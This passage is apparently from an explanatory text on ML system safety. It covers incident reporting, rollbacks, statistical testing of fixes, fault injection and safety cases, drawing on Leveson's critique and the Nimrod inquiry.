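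Incident reports can reveal faults that a company isn't measuring. They work well for a car that drives into a closed lane, because many people can see it. But a defendant may never learn that a face search led to their arrest, and a teenager may not connect a low mood with a feed. For face recognition and recommender systems, a company or regulator has to look for harm by sampling cases and following them up.

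Restoring the previous version, called a rollback, is often the fastest remedy. It can remove a newly introduced fault before anyone understands the cause, but not a fault that the old version also had. In a recommender system, the faulty version may have changed what users watched, and their viewing records from that period will influence the restored model unless engineers remove them.

A correction needs its own test, since Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after the company changed the software. Engineers can replay the original incidents and then vary the details, to test the new software on more than the exact cases that prompted it. They also need to check that other behaviour hasn't got worse. By the rule of three, if the old version failed once in 200 encounters, 600 encounters without a failure are good evidence that the new one is better. Showing that it fails a tenth as often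 takes 6,000 encounters without a failure.

Engineers can test the safeguards in the same way. *Safety* suggests feeding wrong predictions into a running system to see whether the rest of it can handle them. That would be reckless in a car with passengers, but engineers could do it on a test track, or in a video feed by giving harmless videos false labels.

### Safety cases

When a system has many safeguards, it can be hard to tell whether the system as a whole is safe enough. A safety case sets out the argument that it is. It starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller and smaller claims until evidence can support each one.

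For the pedestrian example with the error budget, the main claim might be that missed detections cause at most one collision in 100 million miles. It depends on three smaller claims:

- Cars have to slow down or steer for a pedestrian at most once every 10 miles.
- The camera model misses at most one of those pedestrians in 100,000.
- The radar catches 99% of the pedestrians that the camera model misses.

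Mileage records could support the first claim, and tests could support the second. The third is the hardest to support, and if it proves false, a reader can see at once that the main claim no longer holds.

Herd and colleagues want safety cases to change as evidence from the road arrives. They put their separate estimates for each situation into a contract for the component, and engineers update the contract with new data. The contract for a camera model can then support the assumptions of the planning software that uses the model's output. The researchers have tried this only for single components. They note that current safety cases use numbers for some components and qualitative arguments for the rest, which leaves much to the reader's judgement.

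The main criticism is that a safety case can be written to persuade. The people who write it usually work for the company that wants approval and know what conclusion they have to reach. Leveson argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook contrary evidence. She recommended trying to show that the system is unsafe instead.

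The best-known flawed safety case was completed in 2005 for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have found the fire hazard. The people who prepared the 2005 case had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the task as paperwork.

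Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and clearer. He proposed calling them "risk cases" to direct attention to what could go wrong. For a learned model, a reviewer could ask the developer to state in advance which results would disprove each claim, and then check whether anyone has looked for those results.
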